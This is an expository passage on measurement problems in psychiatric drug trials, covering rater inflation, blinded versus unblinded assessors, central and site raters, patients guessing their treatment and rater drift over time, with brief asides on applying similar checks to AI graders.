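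A rating error that differs between the drug and placebo groups biases the measured effect of the drug. If raters guess who is on the drug and record two extra points of improvement for those patients, the drug's apparent advantage grows by two points. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) proposes correcting for such errors with a calibration sample, a group of people outside the trial whom researchers measure with both the trial's method and an accurate one. Psychiatry has no error-free score, so a trial could only adjust one set of raters' scores to match another's.

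Inflation that is equal in both groups can still hurt a trial by letting in milder patients. They have less room to improve, so both groups' scores may end up bunched near the bottom of the scale, and drugs may also do less for them. Kirsch, Deacon and colleagues (2008), in *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits*, used trials submitted to US regulators and found a larger advantage over placebo in patients who were more severely ill at the start. Suppose the drug's advantage is three points in patients who are ill enough for the trial and one point in the rest, who make up a third of those admitted. The average advantage falls to 2.3 points, and the trial needs about 65% more patients, a larger increase than if reliability had slipped from 1.0 to 0.8.

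Raters also don't inflate every score by the same amount. If half the patients get six extra points and half get none, the average shift is still three points, but the uneven shifts add to the spread of recorded improvements. In the example with a true effect of 0.4, the trial would need 16% more patients to be as likely to find the effect. Central raters could therefore help by keeping out ineligible patients or by removing uneven inflation, even though the smaller placebo response doesn't help by itself.

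The idea that a high placebo response ruins trials comes partly from comparing trials with each other, which is misleading. If a hundred identical trials tested a drug whose true average improvement was 12 points, against 9 on placebo, their results would still vary by chance. In a trial where the placebo group happened to improve by 7, the drug would appear better by 5 points. Where the placebo group happened to improve by 11, the drug would appear better by only 1. Across the hundred trials, low placebo responses would go with large drug effects, even though the trials differed only by chance.

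Whitlock, Woodward and Alexander (2019), in *Is High Placebo Response Really a Problem in Depression Trials?*, tried to allow for this when comparing the share of patients who responded in the drug and placebo groups of 122 depression trials. Using a method that allows for chance variation in both rates, they found that each 10-point rise in the placebo response rate went with a 10-point rise in the drug response rate, so the drug's advantage stayed at about 18 percentage points. An ordinary regression showed only a 6-point rise in the drug rate, which makes the drug's advantage appear to shrink as placebo response grows. Whitlock and colleagues conclude that reducing the placebo response would probably reduce the drug response by a similar amount.

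Their method has its own weakness. It gives a one-for-one relationship whenever the two response rates vary equally from trial to trial, even if they are only loosely related, so the result fits their conclusion without proving it. Trials with a placebo lead-in support the conclusion better. In these trials, everyone first takes placebo for a short time, and the researchers drop the patients who improve most. According to Whitlock and colleagues, reviews found that lead-ins lowered the placebo response somewhat, but found little sign that they increased the drug's advantage over placebo.

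### Good and bad interviews in one trial

A phase II antidepressant trial with 34 raters at 20 centers provides some evidence that interviewing affects whether a trial detects a drug's effect. Outside reviewers listened to 56 baseline Hamilton interviews, a random quarter of the total. They scored them with the Rater Applied Performance Scale (RAPS), which covers whether a rater keeps to the interview guide, asks suitable follow-up questions, clears up ambiguous answers and avoids leading the patient.

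Over the whole trial, patients improved by 9.7 points on paroxetine, an established antidepressant, and by 9.2 on placebo, so the trial failed to detect the drug. The results in the sampled patients depended heavily on the quality of their baseline interview:

| Baseline interview | Patients | Paroxetine | Placebo | Drug's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or excellent | 22 | 11.6 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
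| Fair or unsatisfactory | 34 | 7.6 | 10.4 | −2.9 |

The difference between the two rows was statistically significant, and the interviews took place at baseline, so the treatment can't have affected their quality. But 22 patients is very few, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.8-point advantage runs from about 1.4 to 12.3 points. The drug's advantage after good interviews could have been modest or implausibly large.

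The contrast is also larger than the theory predicts. Random error should leave the drug's advantage in points about the same and only make it harder to distinguish from noise. Bad interviews might also have let people into the trials who weren't really depressed, which could reduce the advantage to zero but would not make placebo patients do better than patients on the drug. Chance probably exaggerated the contrast and may account for most of it. Clinics with good interviewers may also have differed in other ways, such as which patients they recruited or how closely they followed them.

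*Magnitude of change with antidepressants and placebo in antidepressant clinical trials* (Khan, Faucett and Brown, 2014) reports that a similar analysis by Cogger, published in 2007, found a much larger effect of paroxetine where interviewers kept to a set format, asked the same questions and took enough time. Cogger also used a sample of taped interviews from a paroxetine trial, possibly the same one, so the two findings may not be independent. Both analyses compare raters who already interviewed well with raters who didn't, so they don't show whether supervising ordinary raters makes them better at detecting a drug's effect, which is what a sponsor needs to know.

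### Supervised interviews at one clinic

Khan and colleagues looked at this in four eight-week trials that one company ran at Khan's clinic in Washington State. Three tested levomilnacipran and one tested vilazodone, both US-approved antidepressants. In two of the levomilnacipran trials, raters used a structured guide for the MADRS interview and taped each session. Outside monitors judged the tapes on the RAPS and soon sent back comments. In the other two trials, the same raters did traditional interviews without the guide, taping or outside review.

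| | Taped and appraised | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| MADRS score needed for entry | 30 | 26 |
| Average score at entry | 37 | 32 |
| Patients given placebo | 22 | 37 |
| Patients given the drug | 41 | 48 |
| Improvement on placebo | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Improvement on the drug | 13.5 | 13.7 |
| Drug's advantage | 2.0 | 8.3 |

At this clinic, the drugs clearly beat placebo in the traditional trials (p < 0.001) but not in the taped ones (p = 0.48). Khan and colleagues warn that if every trial had used the taped format, regulators might not have approved either drug.

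Site raters scored every patient in all four trials, so this is evidence about monitoring, not central rating, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge. The company also changed the guide, the taping and the feedback together, so even a clear result wouldn't identify which change made things worse.

The two p-values make the result look clearer than it is. The relevant comparison is between the drug's advantage in one format and its advantage in the other. These differed by 6.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.7, calculated from the published averages and spreads. A gap at least that large would come up by chance about one time in eleven if the format made no difference. Even this calculation overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats patients as independent when they came from only two trials of each kind. The later analysis also wasn't a fresh test of the idea, because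 Khan and colleagues had included these four trials in an earlier analysis of seven, which had already found a larger placebo response with taped interviews.

The higher entry threshold does not easily explain the larger placebo response. A higher threshold gives raters more reason to inflate scores and selects more patients whose scores were high by chance. But both effects should also have increased the recorded improvement on the drug, which was nearly the same in the two sets of trials. The threshold could still matter if the drugs worked differently in sicker patients. The two sets also differed in the drugs they tested, since vilazodone was tested only in the traditional format.

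Khan and colleagues asked raters and patients what the taped sessions were like. One rater said being monitored shifted attention from the patient to the wording of the form. One patient felt watched and under pressure to behave well. But if patients played down their symptoms on tape, their scores should have been too low at both baseline and the end of the trial. These comments suggest that supervision has drawbacks, but they don't explain why it would make placebo patients in particular seem to improve.

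The finding contradicts the paroxetine analyses less directly than it appears to. A clinician who naturally asks good follow-up questions may get better information than one who asks them because someone will grade the tape. Sponsors might therefore gain more by choosing good interviewers at the start than by monitoring whoever the clinic employs, but none of these studies compared the two approaches.

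### Trials that relied on central raters

*Use of remote centralized raters via live 2-way video* (2008) describes the first randomized schizophrenia trial to use central raters. These raters interviewed patients from 32 sites by video every week. After six weeks, PANSS scores had fallen by 15.2 points in the 68 patients on olanzapine, an established antipsychotic, and by 4.4 in the 68 on placebo, a standardized effect of 0.48. Screening scores did not bunch near the entry cutoff, which they would have done if raters had been inflating them to get patients into the trial.

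So central raters can detect a drug that works. But the trial's effect size of 0.48 is almost the same as the average for antipsychotics (0.47 across 167 placebo-controlled trials), and most of those trials used site raters. The trial had no site ratings of the same patients, so it doesn't show that central raters did better than site raters would have.

A depression trial that Oren and colleagues presented at a conference in 2008 used central rating but found no significant benefit from either drug it tested. As Khan and colleagues describe it, the central raters decided who was eligible and scored the main outcome. They interviewed patients by video without knowing how far along in the trial each patient was, and a different rater saw the patient at each visit. Patients on escitalopram, an approved antidepressant, did not improve significantly more than patients on placebo, and those on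 the experimental drug did significantly worse than those on placebo (p = 0.04).

Escitalopram is known to work, so this result is better evidence about the trial than about the drug, but it isn't strong evidence against central rating. BiotechHunter's registry entry, *Study of BMS-562086 in the Treatment of Outpatients With Major Depressive Disorder*, which appears to describe the same trial, lists 271 participants and three treatments. If the groups were equal, each had about 90 patients. With an observed effect of 0.3, a trial comparing two groups of that size would detect the drug's effect only about half the time. Whitlock and colleagues cite an estimate that half of all placebo-controlled trials of approved antidepressants fail, so this failure would not be surprising even if central raters were somewhat better than site raters.

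In an early international trial of pimavanserin, a drug for psychosis in Parkinson's disease, central raters scored patients in North America and site raters scored them elsewhere. The trial failed overall, but there were signs of a benefit in North America. In Neurology Reviews' *Pimavanserin May Relieve Parkinson's Disease Psychosis* (2015), Roger Mills of Acadia, which developed the drug, says that the different rating methods probably caused the regional difference. Other differences between the regions, such as their clinics, patients or usual care, may have caused it instead.

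Acadia then ran a trial in North America alone, with central raters throughout. *Pimavanserin for patients with Parkinson's disease psychosis* (Cummings, Isaacson and colleagues, 2014) reports that it succeeded, with a standardized effect of 0.50 in 185 patients. However, the company had made other changes to control the placebo response. All patients first had two weeks of a simple social therapy with their caregivers, so that any improvement from extra attention would come before baseline. The trial also used a shorter version of the symptom scale, though this probably made little difference, because the effect was 0.50 on the longer version too.

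The more useful comparison is within the successful trial. Site investigators, who did not know the central raters' scores, rated each patient's overall severity and improvement and found effects of 0.52 and 0.51. Caregivers filled in a questionnaire about their own burden, which showed an effect of 0.50. The scales measure different things, so equal effects don't prove that the raters were equally good. But if the trial had succeeded because of central rating, the site investigators would probably have found a noticeably smaller effect, and they didn't.

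### Both kinds of rater in one trial

The fairest way to compare site and central raters is to have them score the same patients, because differences in their scores then can't come from the drug or from who enrolled. Few published reports do this with live interviews throughout a trial, as Targum and Catania note, and the existing results conflict.

*The Importance of Rigor in Post-Baseline Assessments in CNS Clinical Trials*, by Williams, Popp and colleagues, describes a schizophrenia trial that compared two experimental treatments and an established drug with placebo. The established drug and one experimental treatment beat placebo on the central raters' scores, but only the established drug did on the site raters' scores. The central raters used the PANSS and the site raters used the Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale, so the choice of scale may explain the difference. Nobody knew whether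 the experimental treatment worked, so the central raters' extra positive result may also have been wrong. Three of the four investigators worked for MedAvante, the central-rating company.

Targum, Wedel and colleagues, in *A comparative analysis between site-based and centralized ratings and patient self-ratings*, found the opposite in a depression trial of buspirone, an anxiety drug, combined with melatonin. On the Inventory of Depressive Symptoms, the combination did significantly better than placebo when site raters scored patients (p = 0.030), but not when central raters did (p = 0.124).

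Those p-values make the two groups of raters look further apart than they were. They correspond to drug effects of about 2.2 and 1.5 standard errors. If the two estimates had a correlation of 0.8, the gap between them would be about one standard error of the difference, which could easily arise by chance. The combination isn't an established treatment for depression, so the site raters may have detected a real effect that the central raters missed, or recorded one that wasn't there.

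Patients in that trial also rated themselves, and their ratings agreed with neither group of clinicians. They scored themselves as more depressed than the central raters did at baseline and less depressed than either group did at the end. Their scores showed no significant advantage for the combination over placebo. They did show a significant advantage over buspirone alone (p = 0.030), which neither group of clinicians found. With three sets of ratings and several comparisons, some significant results are likely to occur by chance, so it would be unwise to rank the raters by which effects their ratings showed.

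The EMERGENT-1 schizophrenia trial gives a firmer result, because the drug's advantage was large and the outside raters scored recordings of the same interviews. KarXT's advantage was 12.8 points in the site raters' scores and 7.0 points in the outside raters' scores. Dividing these by the spread of patients' improvements gives standardized effects of about 0.89 and 0.58. With effects of those sizes, a trial that relied on the outside raters would need about 2.3 times as many patients as one that relied on the site raters. Targum and colleagues also found that the drug's benefit for negative symptoms, such as emotional withdrawal, was significant in the site raters' scores (p = 0.0005) but not in the outside raters' scores.

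The outside raters' scores were less spread out, which on its own would have made the drug's effect easier to detect, but the drug's advantage shrank by more. If site raters had partly guessed who was on KarXT, the extra patients would be needed to get a less biased answer. But better blinding did not make this trial more likely to find an effect.

The most promising use of second raters is in choosing who enters a trial. In the buspirone and melatonin trial, Targum and colleagues also tried requiring two ratings to agree within a set range. This reduced the placebo response and increased the drug's advantage, as one would expect if raters tended to disagree about patients who shouldn't have been enrolled. However, the lead investigator worked for Clintara, which sold this kind of double scoring. The trial also wasn't designed around the agreement rule, and a trial that was would test it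 much better.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned patients or clinics to site or central rating while testing a drug already known to work. Such a trial would have to be very large. Even if both kinds of rater scored every patient and central rating raised the outcome's reliability from 0.5 to 0.9, a trial of a drug with a true effect of 0.4 would need about 1,100 patients per group for an 80% chance of showing that central raters detected the effect better. Pooling many trials in which both kinds of rater scored the same patients would cost less, but sponsors would have to release the ratings from failed trials as well as successful ones.

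## What happens when the rater knows the treatment or the visit

Central raters differ from site raters in their training, employer and distance from the patient, as well as in what they know, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of blinding. Some trials, few of them psychiatric, test that effect more directly by having two assessors score the same outcome in the same patients, one who knows each patient's treatment and one who doesn't. On average, the assessors who know the treatment report a larger benefit from the new treatment. There is less evidence about what happens when raters know the visit. Blinding the rater doesn't stop patients from working out what they are taking.

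### Two assessors, one of them blinded

In *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013), Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues found 24 randomized trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors used the same rating scale. Sixteen of these trials, with 2,854 patients, had enough data to pool. The treatment effect was 0.23 standard deviations larger in the unblinded assessors' scores (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). The blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by about 68%.

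In a depression trial where patients' improvements have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would add about 1.7 points to the drug's apparent advantage. That is more than half of the three-point effect that the agomelatine trial's investigators considered clinically important. With 98 patients per group, a trial of a drug that doesn't work would find a statistically significant benefit about 36% of the time, compared with 2.5% without the bias.

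Only two of the 16 trials were psychiatric. One compared aerobic exercise with relaxation in 75 patients with panic disorder. The blinded rater's scores favored relaxation by 0.40 standard deviations, while the unblinded rater's scores showed almost no difference between the treatments, a shift of 0.35 toward exercise, the experimental treatment. The trial was so small that chance could easily account for this shift. The other trial compared olanzapine and clozapine in 980 patients at risk of suicide, and its two sets of ratings differed by only 0.04.

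A few trials outside psychiatry account for much of the average. The largest gap, 1.10 standard deviations, came from a trial of a wrinkle filler in which the treating doctor judged each face in person and three other investigators judged photographs. When Hróbjartsson and colleagues set aside the trials on wrinkles, angina and Parkinson's disease, the other nine had a pooled gap of 0.06. Those nine trials provide little evidence of a bias of 0.2, but they can't rule one out.

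In the wrinkle trial, as in comparisons of site and central raters, the assessors differed in what they saw as well as in what they knew. The average gap was 0.30 in the ten trials where the two assessors used different procedures. It was 0.09 in the six where they used the same procedure, with a confidence interval that included zero. Some of the overall gap of 0.23 may therefore come from judging a photograph or video instead of a live patient.

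Good agreement between raters does not protect against this kind of bias. The scale in the wrinkle trial had a high reported ICC of 0.87.

A second review, *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* by Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound has healed. It pooled 21 trials with 4,391 patients, but only two of the trials were in neurology or psychiatry. Unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio, a standard measure of treatment effect, by an average of 36%. Compared with blinded assessors, they counted 35% fewer treatment failures among patients on the new treatment and 18% fewer among the controls.

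In a typical trial, reclassifying only about 3% of patients would have removed a bias of this size. Suppose a blinded assessor counts 40 failures among 100 treated patients and 50 among 100 controls, which gives an odds ratio of 0.67. If an unblinded assessor counts six of those 40 failures as successes, the odds ratio falls to 0.52, even though the two assessors agree on 97% of patients. A harmful-response rate is also calculated from yes-or-no labels, so a grader with a slight preference for one model could distort its comparison with another while making few errors.

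### Comparing blinded trials with unblinded ones

A much larger study, MetaBLIND, found no such bias. Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, collected 142 meta-analyses from Cochrane reviews, covering 1,153 trials. Within each meta-analysis, they compared the effects in blinded and unblinded trials, then averaged the differences.

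Their analysis of blinding outcome assessors used 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes. A ratio of odds ratios below 1 would mean that unblinded trials exaggerated the benefit. The ratio was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18). For the most subjective outcomes, which include Hamilton depression scores, it was 1.10. That estimate suggests slightly less benefit in unblinded trials, but its interval, 0.75 to 1.63, is also compatible with exaggeration.

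| Outcome | Comparison | Trials | Unblinded relative to blinded assessors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Same patients | 16 | Effect 0.23 SD larger | 0.06 to 0.40 larger |
| Rating scale | Different trials | 108 | Effect 0.02 SD smaller | 0.22 larger to 0.26 smaller |
| Yes or no | Same patients | 21 | Odds ratio multiplied by 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Yes or no | Different trials | 289 | Odds ratio multiplied by 1.01 | 0.85 to 1.20 |

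The two approaches' results conflict less than they appear to. For rating scales, the estimates differ by 0.25 standard deviations. If the true bias were the same, there would be about a one in ten probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance. For yes-or-no outcomes, the corresponding probability is about one in 25.

Comparisons between trials can also miss a real bias, because blinded and unblinded trials differ in other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues point out that a trial that takes a wide range of patients and does little to make them stick to the treatment may be less likely to use blinding, and the treatment may also do less good in it. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 in the unblinded trials and their assessors add 0.2. The measured effect is then 0.5, the same as in blinded trials with a true effect of 0.5, so the comparison would show no bias. But other flaws that tend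 to accompany a lack of blinding, such as staff being able to foresee the next patient's treatment, should make the bias look too large.

It is also hard to tell who was blinded. The MetaBLIND team usually had to rely on the published report, and if it described a placebo-controlled drug trial as double-blind, they assumed the assessors were blinded. Some of those assessors will have guessed the treatment. If so, the comparison is partly between two groups of unblinded assessors, which shrinks any difference toward zero.

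The selection of trials matters most for psychiatry. MetaBLIND could use a meta-analysis only if it contained both blinded and unblinded trials. Placebo-controlled antidepressant trials are nearly all double-blind, so a meta-analysis of only these trials could not be included. Only five of the 46 meta-analyses on blinding of assessors concerned mental health, a category that also included cognitive function.

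Comparing two assessors of the same patients avoids most of these problems and gives better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias scores. But investigators rarely use this design, and those who do may have had a particular reason to worry about bias. A later review of 47 studies comparing trials with and without blinding concluded, with low certainty, that unblinded trials may slightly overestimate benefits. None of this gives a dependable figure for psychiatric raters. The closest estimate comes from the EMERGENT-1 schizophrenia trial, where the drug's effect was 0.31 standard deviations larger when scored by site raters than when scored by outside physicians who knew less. That is close to the 0.23 in the pooled trials, but the site raters in EMERGENT-1 were formally blind, and the outside physicians had only sound recordings.

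### Knowing the visit

If a rater knows only the visit number, expecting patients to be better at week 8 would lower final scores in every treatment group. Unlike guessing the treatment, this should leave the gap between the groups about the same.

In *When Placebo Response Isn't Placebo Response* (2014), Modell, a psychiatrist who worked in drug development, argues that the error starts at the first visit after treatment begins. He thinks scores fall then partly because raters no longer need high scores to enroll patients, and partly because raters and patients both expect the treatment to start working. He recommends having computers do the interviews, since a computer has no expectations unless someone programs them in.

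The depression trial by Kobak and colleagues doesn't fit this timing well. A week after baseline, site raters still gave higher scores than central raters who interviewed the same patients. If expectation lowered the site raters' scores, it must have done so later.

Trials in which outside raters scored recordings without knowing the visit give a more direct test. In the five depression trials that Targum and Catania analyzed, site raters' scores averaged 0.3 points higher than the outside raters' at baseline and 0.2 points lower at the end. Knowing the visit therefore seems to have added about half a point to an improvement of roughly 12 points. In EMERGENT-1, the site raters and the outside physicians recorded the same average improvement across all patients, but different improvements within the drug and placebo groups. This pattern fits raters guessing the treatment better than it fits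 raters expecting everyone to improve.

These comparisons could miss some of the effect. A patient who mentions having finished the tablets tells anyone listening which visit it is. A site rater who expects improvement may also ask fewer follow-up questions in week 8, and a listener can score only the answers the patient gave.

A better test would show raters the same recording twice with different labels, so that only their beliefs could change. *Repeatability of flatfish reflex impairment assessments based on video recordings* describes such an experiment, in which participants scored the reflexes of flatfish in video clips labeled with how long each fish had been out of water. Some clips appeared twice, once with the true time and once with a time that was 15 or 30 minutes too long. The paper reports that people who expected time in the air to weaken reflexes were no more likely to give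 the lower score to the clip with the false time.

So a rater's expectations don't always affect scores, even when they are clear. But these participants were at a training workshop and had little to gain from any particular result, and a fish's reflex probably leaves less room for interpretation than a patient's account of feeling sad. The design would be easy to copy with saved AI answers, which a developer can relabel repeatedly.

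### Clinicians' scores and patients' own scores

Patients also rate their own symptoms on questionnaires, and the difference between their scores and clinicians' scores is often cited as evidence of rater bias. *Meta-analysis of the placebo response in antidepressant trials* (2009) pooled 96 studies published between 1980 and 2005. In the placebo groups, the average effect size was 1.85 when observers did the rating and 0.67 when patients rated themselves. The placebo effect in observers' ratings more than doubled over that period, with no similar growth in patients' own ratings.

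These effect sizes measure improvement within the placebo group, so they reflect everything that happened to the patients during the trial. *A Model of Placebo Response in Antidepressant Clinical Trials* sorts the causes into treatment factors (the pill and the attention of clinic staff), measurement factors (bias and error in scoring), and natural history (getting better or worse anyway). Blinding the rater can remove only some of the measurement factors. But treatment factors and natural history should also affect patients' own ratings, so a large difference between those and the raters' scores suggests that measurement is involved.

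An entry threshold can also make the effect size larger on the clinician's scale than on the patient's questionnaire, even if raters are unbiased. The effect size is the average improvement divided by the spread of scores, and a threshold narrows the spread on the scale it applies to, which is usually the clinician's. If the threshold admits the top half of a bell curve, the admitted patients' baseline scores have only about 60% of the original spread. Dividing by that narrower spread would turn an effect of 1.1 into one of 1.85, with no change in how many points anyone improved.

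That could explain much of the gap between 1.85 and 0.67, but probably not all of it. Regression to the mean and inflation at entry would widen the gap, since both mainly affect the scale used to decide admission. They could also help explain the growth since 1980. The 2009 meta-analysis attributes some of that growth to trials enrolling more uniform groups of patients, which would shrink the spread further.

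The scales also measure different things. Hamilton's scale gives up to six points for insomnia, so a patient's score may improve because they are sleeping better, even if they still feel worthless. Self-report questionnaires tend to give more weight to mood and thoughts. Depressed people may also be slow to notice that they have improved, in which case the clinician's score would be more accurate.

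The pattern isn't universal. In the buspirone and melatonin trial, patients reported more improvement than the central raters recorded.

The difference between drug and placebo is better evidence of whether a drug works than the improvement on placebo. An older meta-analysis of 22 antidepressant studies included only those that compared a newer drug with both an established drug and placebo, because clinicians in them would presumably have less at stake and more trouble guessing the treatment than in a trial of one drug against placebo. Clinicians' ratings showed a larger drug effect than patients' ratings, which showed no benefit beyond placebo. This could be because clinicians guessed the treatment from side effects, or because the patient questionnaire was less sensitive to the changes antidepressants produce.

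### Patients who guess their treatment

Raters stay blinded only if patients don't reveal their treatment. In one depression trial, patients revealed it in 8% of interviews, and the investigators needed a second rater to score a transcript with the revealing parts removed. In *Inter-rater reliability of Hamilton depression rating scale using video-recorded interviews*, the researchers cut such remarks from each video before sending it to the blinded rater.

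Even without such slips, the raters in the first trial guessed patients' treatments better than chance, with a kappa of 0.48. Their guesses were unrelated to how much patients' Hamilton scores changed, so a rater can suspect the treatment without the suspicion affecting the score. Comparing raters' guesses with score changes would be useful in every trial and takes almost no effort.

Cutting remarks from a video doesn't change what the patient believes. A trial of the antidepressant citalopram, described in Psychiatric News (2016), tested how much those beliefs matter. Researchers assigned patients either to an open group, who knew they would get citalopram, or to a placebo-controlled group, who knew they might get citalopram or a placebo, and asked them not to tell the study staff which group they were in. The two groups expected similar improvement before the assignment, but afterwards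 the open group expected more. Among the patients who took citalopram, Hamilton scores fell faster in the open group.

Those patients took the same drug, so the difference must come from what they knew, or from something they accidentally revealed to the rater. Some may really have felt better because they were hopeful, and others may have described the same symptoms more cheerfully. A rater who hears only the description can't tell which happened, and blinding the rater doesn't help.

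In *Placebo response mitigation with a participant-focused psychoeducational procedure* (2020), Cohen, Hassman and colleagues told 137 patients with depression or a psychotic disorder that they had an even chance of receiving an experimental antidepressant, then gave all of them placebo for two weeks. Patients who believed they were on the drug reported larger falls in depression and more side effects than those who believed they were on placebo. The belief may have caused the improvement, or patients who happened to improve may have concluded that they were on the drug.

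The trial mainly tested a three-minute talk that staff gave half the patients before each questionnaire, reminding them that nobody expected them to improve and that a placebo should do nothing. Of these patients, 37% reported a meaningful improvement, compared with 69% of the others. What patients think they are supposed to report clearly affects what they do report. But the talk may simply have taught them to report less improvement. The trial also had no drug group, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test whether the talk would make a real drug's effect easier to detect.

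If beliefs do affect what patients report, a trial's result depends on how many patients in each group guess they are on the drug:

bias in the drug's advantage = effect of belief × (share of drug group who believe they got it − share of placebo group who believe they got it)

Suppose believing they are on the drug improves a patient's score by three points. If 60% of the drug group and 40% of the placebo group believe it, the drug's advantage over placebo grows by 0.6 points. If the shares are 95% and 20%, it grows by 2.25 points.

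Psychedelic drugs are the extreme case, because few people who take a full dose doubt that they got the drug. In the second phase 3 trial of therapy with MDMA for post-traumatic stress disorder, published in 2023, raters outside the clinics interviewed patients by video without knowing which treatment they had received. By the end, about 94% of the MDMA group and 75% of the placebo group had guessed their treatment correctly. Both groups had the same therapy, and scores on the trial's clinician-rated scale fell by 23.7 points with MDMA and 14.8 with placebo.

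Guessing could explain the whole 8.9-point difference only if patients' beliefs about which treatment they got changed their scores by about 13 points, nearly as much as the placebo group's total improvement. That seems unlikely, but belief could explain a good part of the difference. Patients who had hoped for MDMA and realized they hadn't got it may also have improved less because they were disappointed.

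The US Food and Drug Administration still raised this problem when it reviewed the application from Lykos Therapeutics, the company developing the treatment, even though the raters were remote and blinded. In June 2024 the agency's outside advisers voted 9 to 2 that the data did not show the treatment worked. That August the agency declined to approve it and asked for another phase 3 trial. The agency had other objections, including missing records of some of the drug's effects, so its decision was not based on blinding alone.

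Trials of psilocybin for depression face the same difficulty. In 2025 Compass Pathways reported that a single 25 mg dose reduced MADRS scores by 3.6 points more than placebo after six weeks, in a trial of 258 patients whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Belief could more easily explain an effect of that size than the one in the MDMA trial. In its other phase 3 trial, Compass gave the comparison group 1 mg of psilocybin instead of a placebo, so that it could truthfully tell every patient to expect the drug. But a dose that small has little noticeable effect, so many patients can probably still tell which dose they received.

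## How far trained raters drift, and whether retraining holds them

A rater who knows neither the treatment nor the visit can still score the same symptoms differently in December than in January. Many trials enroll patients for years, so some sponsors recalibrate raters during the trial. The evidence on how much trained raters drift is thin and inconsistent. In one study they agreed noticeably less with experts after a year, while in another they stayed close to the standard for three years. Raters tend to agree more with their reviewers as a monitored trial goes on, but no published psychiatric trial seems to have compared retrained raters with similar raters who weren't retrained.

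### How trials recalibrate raters

The protocol for the *Multisite randomised controlled trial of trauma-focused cognitive behaviour therapy for psychosis* requires assessors to reach more than 80% agreement with the trial coordinators' ratings of training videos before they see a patient. They then record their own interviews, and a coordinator scores each assessor's recordings until the two again agree on more than 80% of ratings. The team repeats this every four to six months.

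Other teams schedule reliability checks by number of patients instead of by months. In *The impact of Duration of Untreated Psychosis on functioning*, raters repeated their reliability exercise after every 20 new participants. West and colleagues say only that periodic retraining "may be relevant" in longer studies, and may be most useful when raters also seldom use the scale.

Opler and colleagues describe a newer form of group session in which small teams, often from one clinic or country, agree on a score while a trainer keeps them to the scale's rules. Between sessions, reviewers listen to recordings and software flags odd combinations of scores. On the PANSS, for example, blunted affect, emotional withdrawal and poor rapport usually rise and fall together, so a form that rates one as extreme and the others as absent should be checked. A reviewer then has to decide whether the rater made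 a mistake or the patient is unusual.

Opler and colleagues argue that retraining only the raters with real errors takes fewer resources than retraining everyone every three to six months. But flags of this kind catch only errors that break the expected pattern, so they would miss a rater who scores every symptom one point too low, because those scores are still consistent with each other.

### Drifting together and drifting apart

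Suppose experts scored a recorded interview at 20, and three raters score it in January and again in December:

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 19 | 20 | 21 | 20 |
| December, if they drift together | 16 | 17 | 18 | 17 |
| December, if they drift apart | 15 | 20 | 25 | 20 |

When raters drift apart, they disagree more, so the ICC falls and any patient scored by two raters may reveal the problem. If they drift in the same direction, they still agree as well as before, and the change shows only against a fixed standard, such as an old recording whose expert score stays the same. An anchor set for an LLM judge uses the same idea. Human raters may remember an old recording, but with a new one they can seem to have got worse when the patient is just harder to rate.

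Recalibration can make shared drift worse. West and colleagues allow a trial to judge raters by how well they agree with each other instead of with an expert panel. If most of the group has drifted three points in the same direction, the one rater who hasn't will look like the outlier, and retraining will move her scores toward the group's error.

Raters who drift apart add random error, so the trial needs more patients. When raters all drift in the same direction, they do less harm to the comparison between drug and placebo, because patients enter both groups throughout the trial and the shift affects both about equally. Shared drift can still change the recorded placebo response and the severity of the patients who meet the entry threshold.

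Khan, Yavorsky and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Sources of Unreliability*, broke down the variation in PANSS scores from a failed schizophrenia trial by source. The trial's 59 raters were trained only at the start. If individual raters drifted in different directions, this would show up in the share of variation that depends on the combination of rater and visit. That share averaged 10% to 12% for symptoms such as delusions and hallucinations.

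These percentages are hard to trust. For delusions among placebo responders, the published table lists variance estimates of 0.102 and 0.100 as 3% and 15% of the total. Raters in a trial also mostly see their own clinic's patients, so differences between raters are hard to separate from differences between patients. The trial's overall ICC rose from 0.70 at baseline to 0.77 at the end, with no retraining. The rise may only mean that patients' scores varied more by then, but it doesn't suggest that the raters drifted far apart. ProPhase, a company that trains raters, paid for the analysis.

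### A year after training

Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues (2011), in *Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D*, had the same 167 raters score two recorded interviews with depressed patients on the 17-item Hamilton scale, once after online training and again 12 months later. Their intraclass correlation (ICC) fell from 0.752 to 0.730, and their concordance with the experts' ratings from 99.3% to 87%.

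The fall in the ICC hardly matters. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need about 3% more patients (0.752 ÷ 0.730 = 1.03), or 134 per group instead of 130 for a drug with a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations. A trial that measured change from baseline would need about 5% more, if both ratings lost this much reliability and patients' true severity at the two visits correlated at 0.5.

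The fall in concordance looks far worse, because the share of ratings that missed the experts' standard rose from 0.7% to 13%. If raters had simply become more erratic, the variance of their errors would have had to roughly triple to produce that rise, and the ICC would have fallen to about 0.5. This assumes that the errors follow a bell curve and that a rating counts as concordant when it is within a fixed distance of the experts'. The ICC barely moved, so the raters probably shared many of the new errors.

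That could mean the raters drifted together, or that the recordings were hard to score. Rothman and colleagues don't define concordance in their abstract. No whole number of raters out of 167 gives 99.3%, so the figure is probably a share of individual item scores. Two Hamilton interviews give 34 item scores per rater. If every rater gave the same wrong scores on the same four items, concordance would be 88% even though the raters agreed perfectly with one another. Their understanding of those items might have shifted over the year, or, if the second test used new interviews, the patients might have given four answers that experts would also disagree about.

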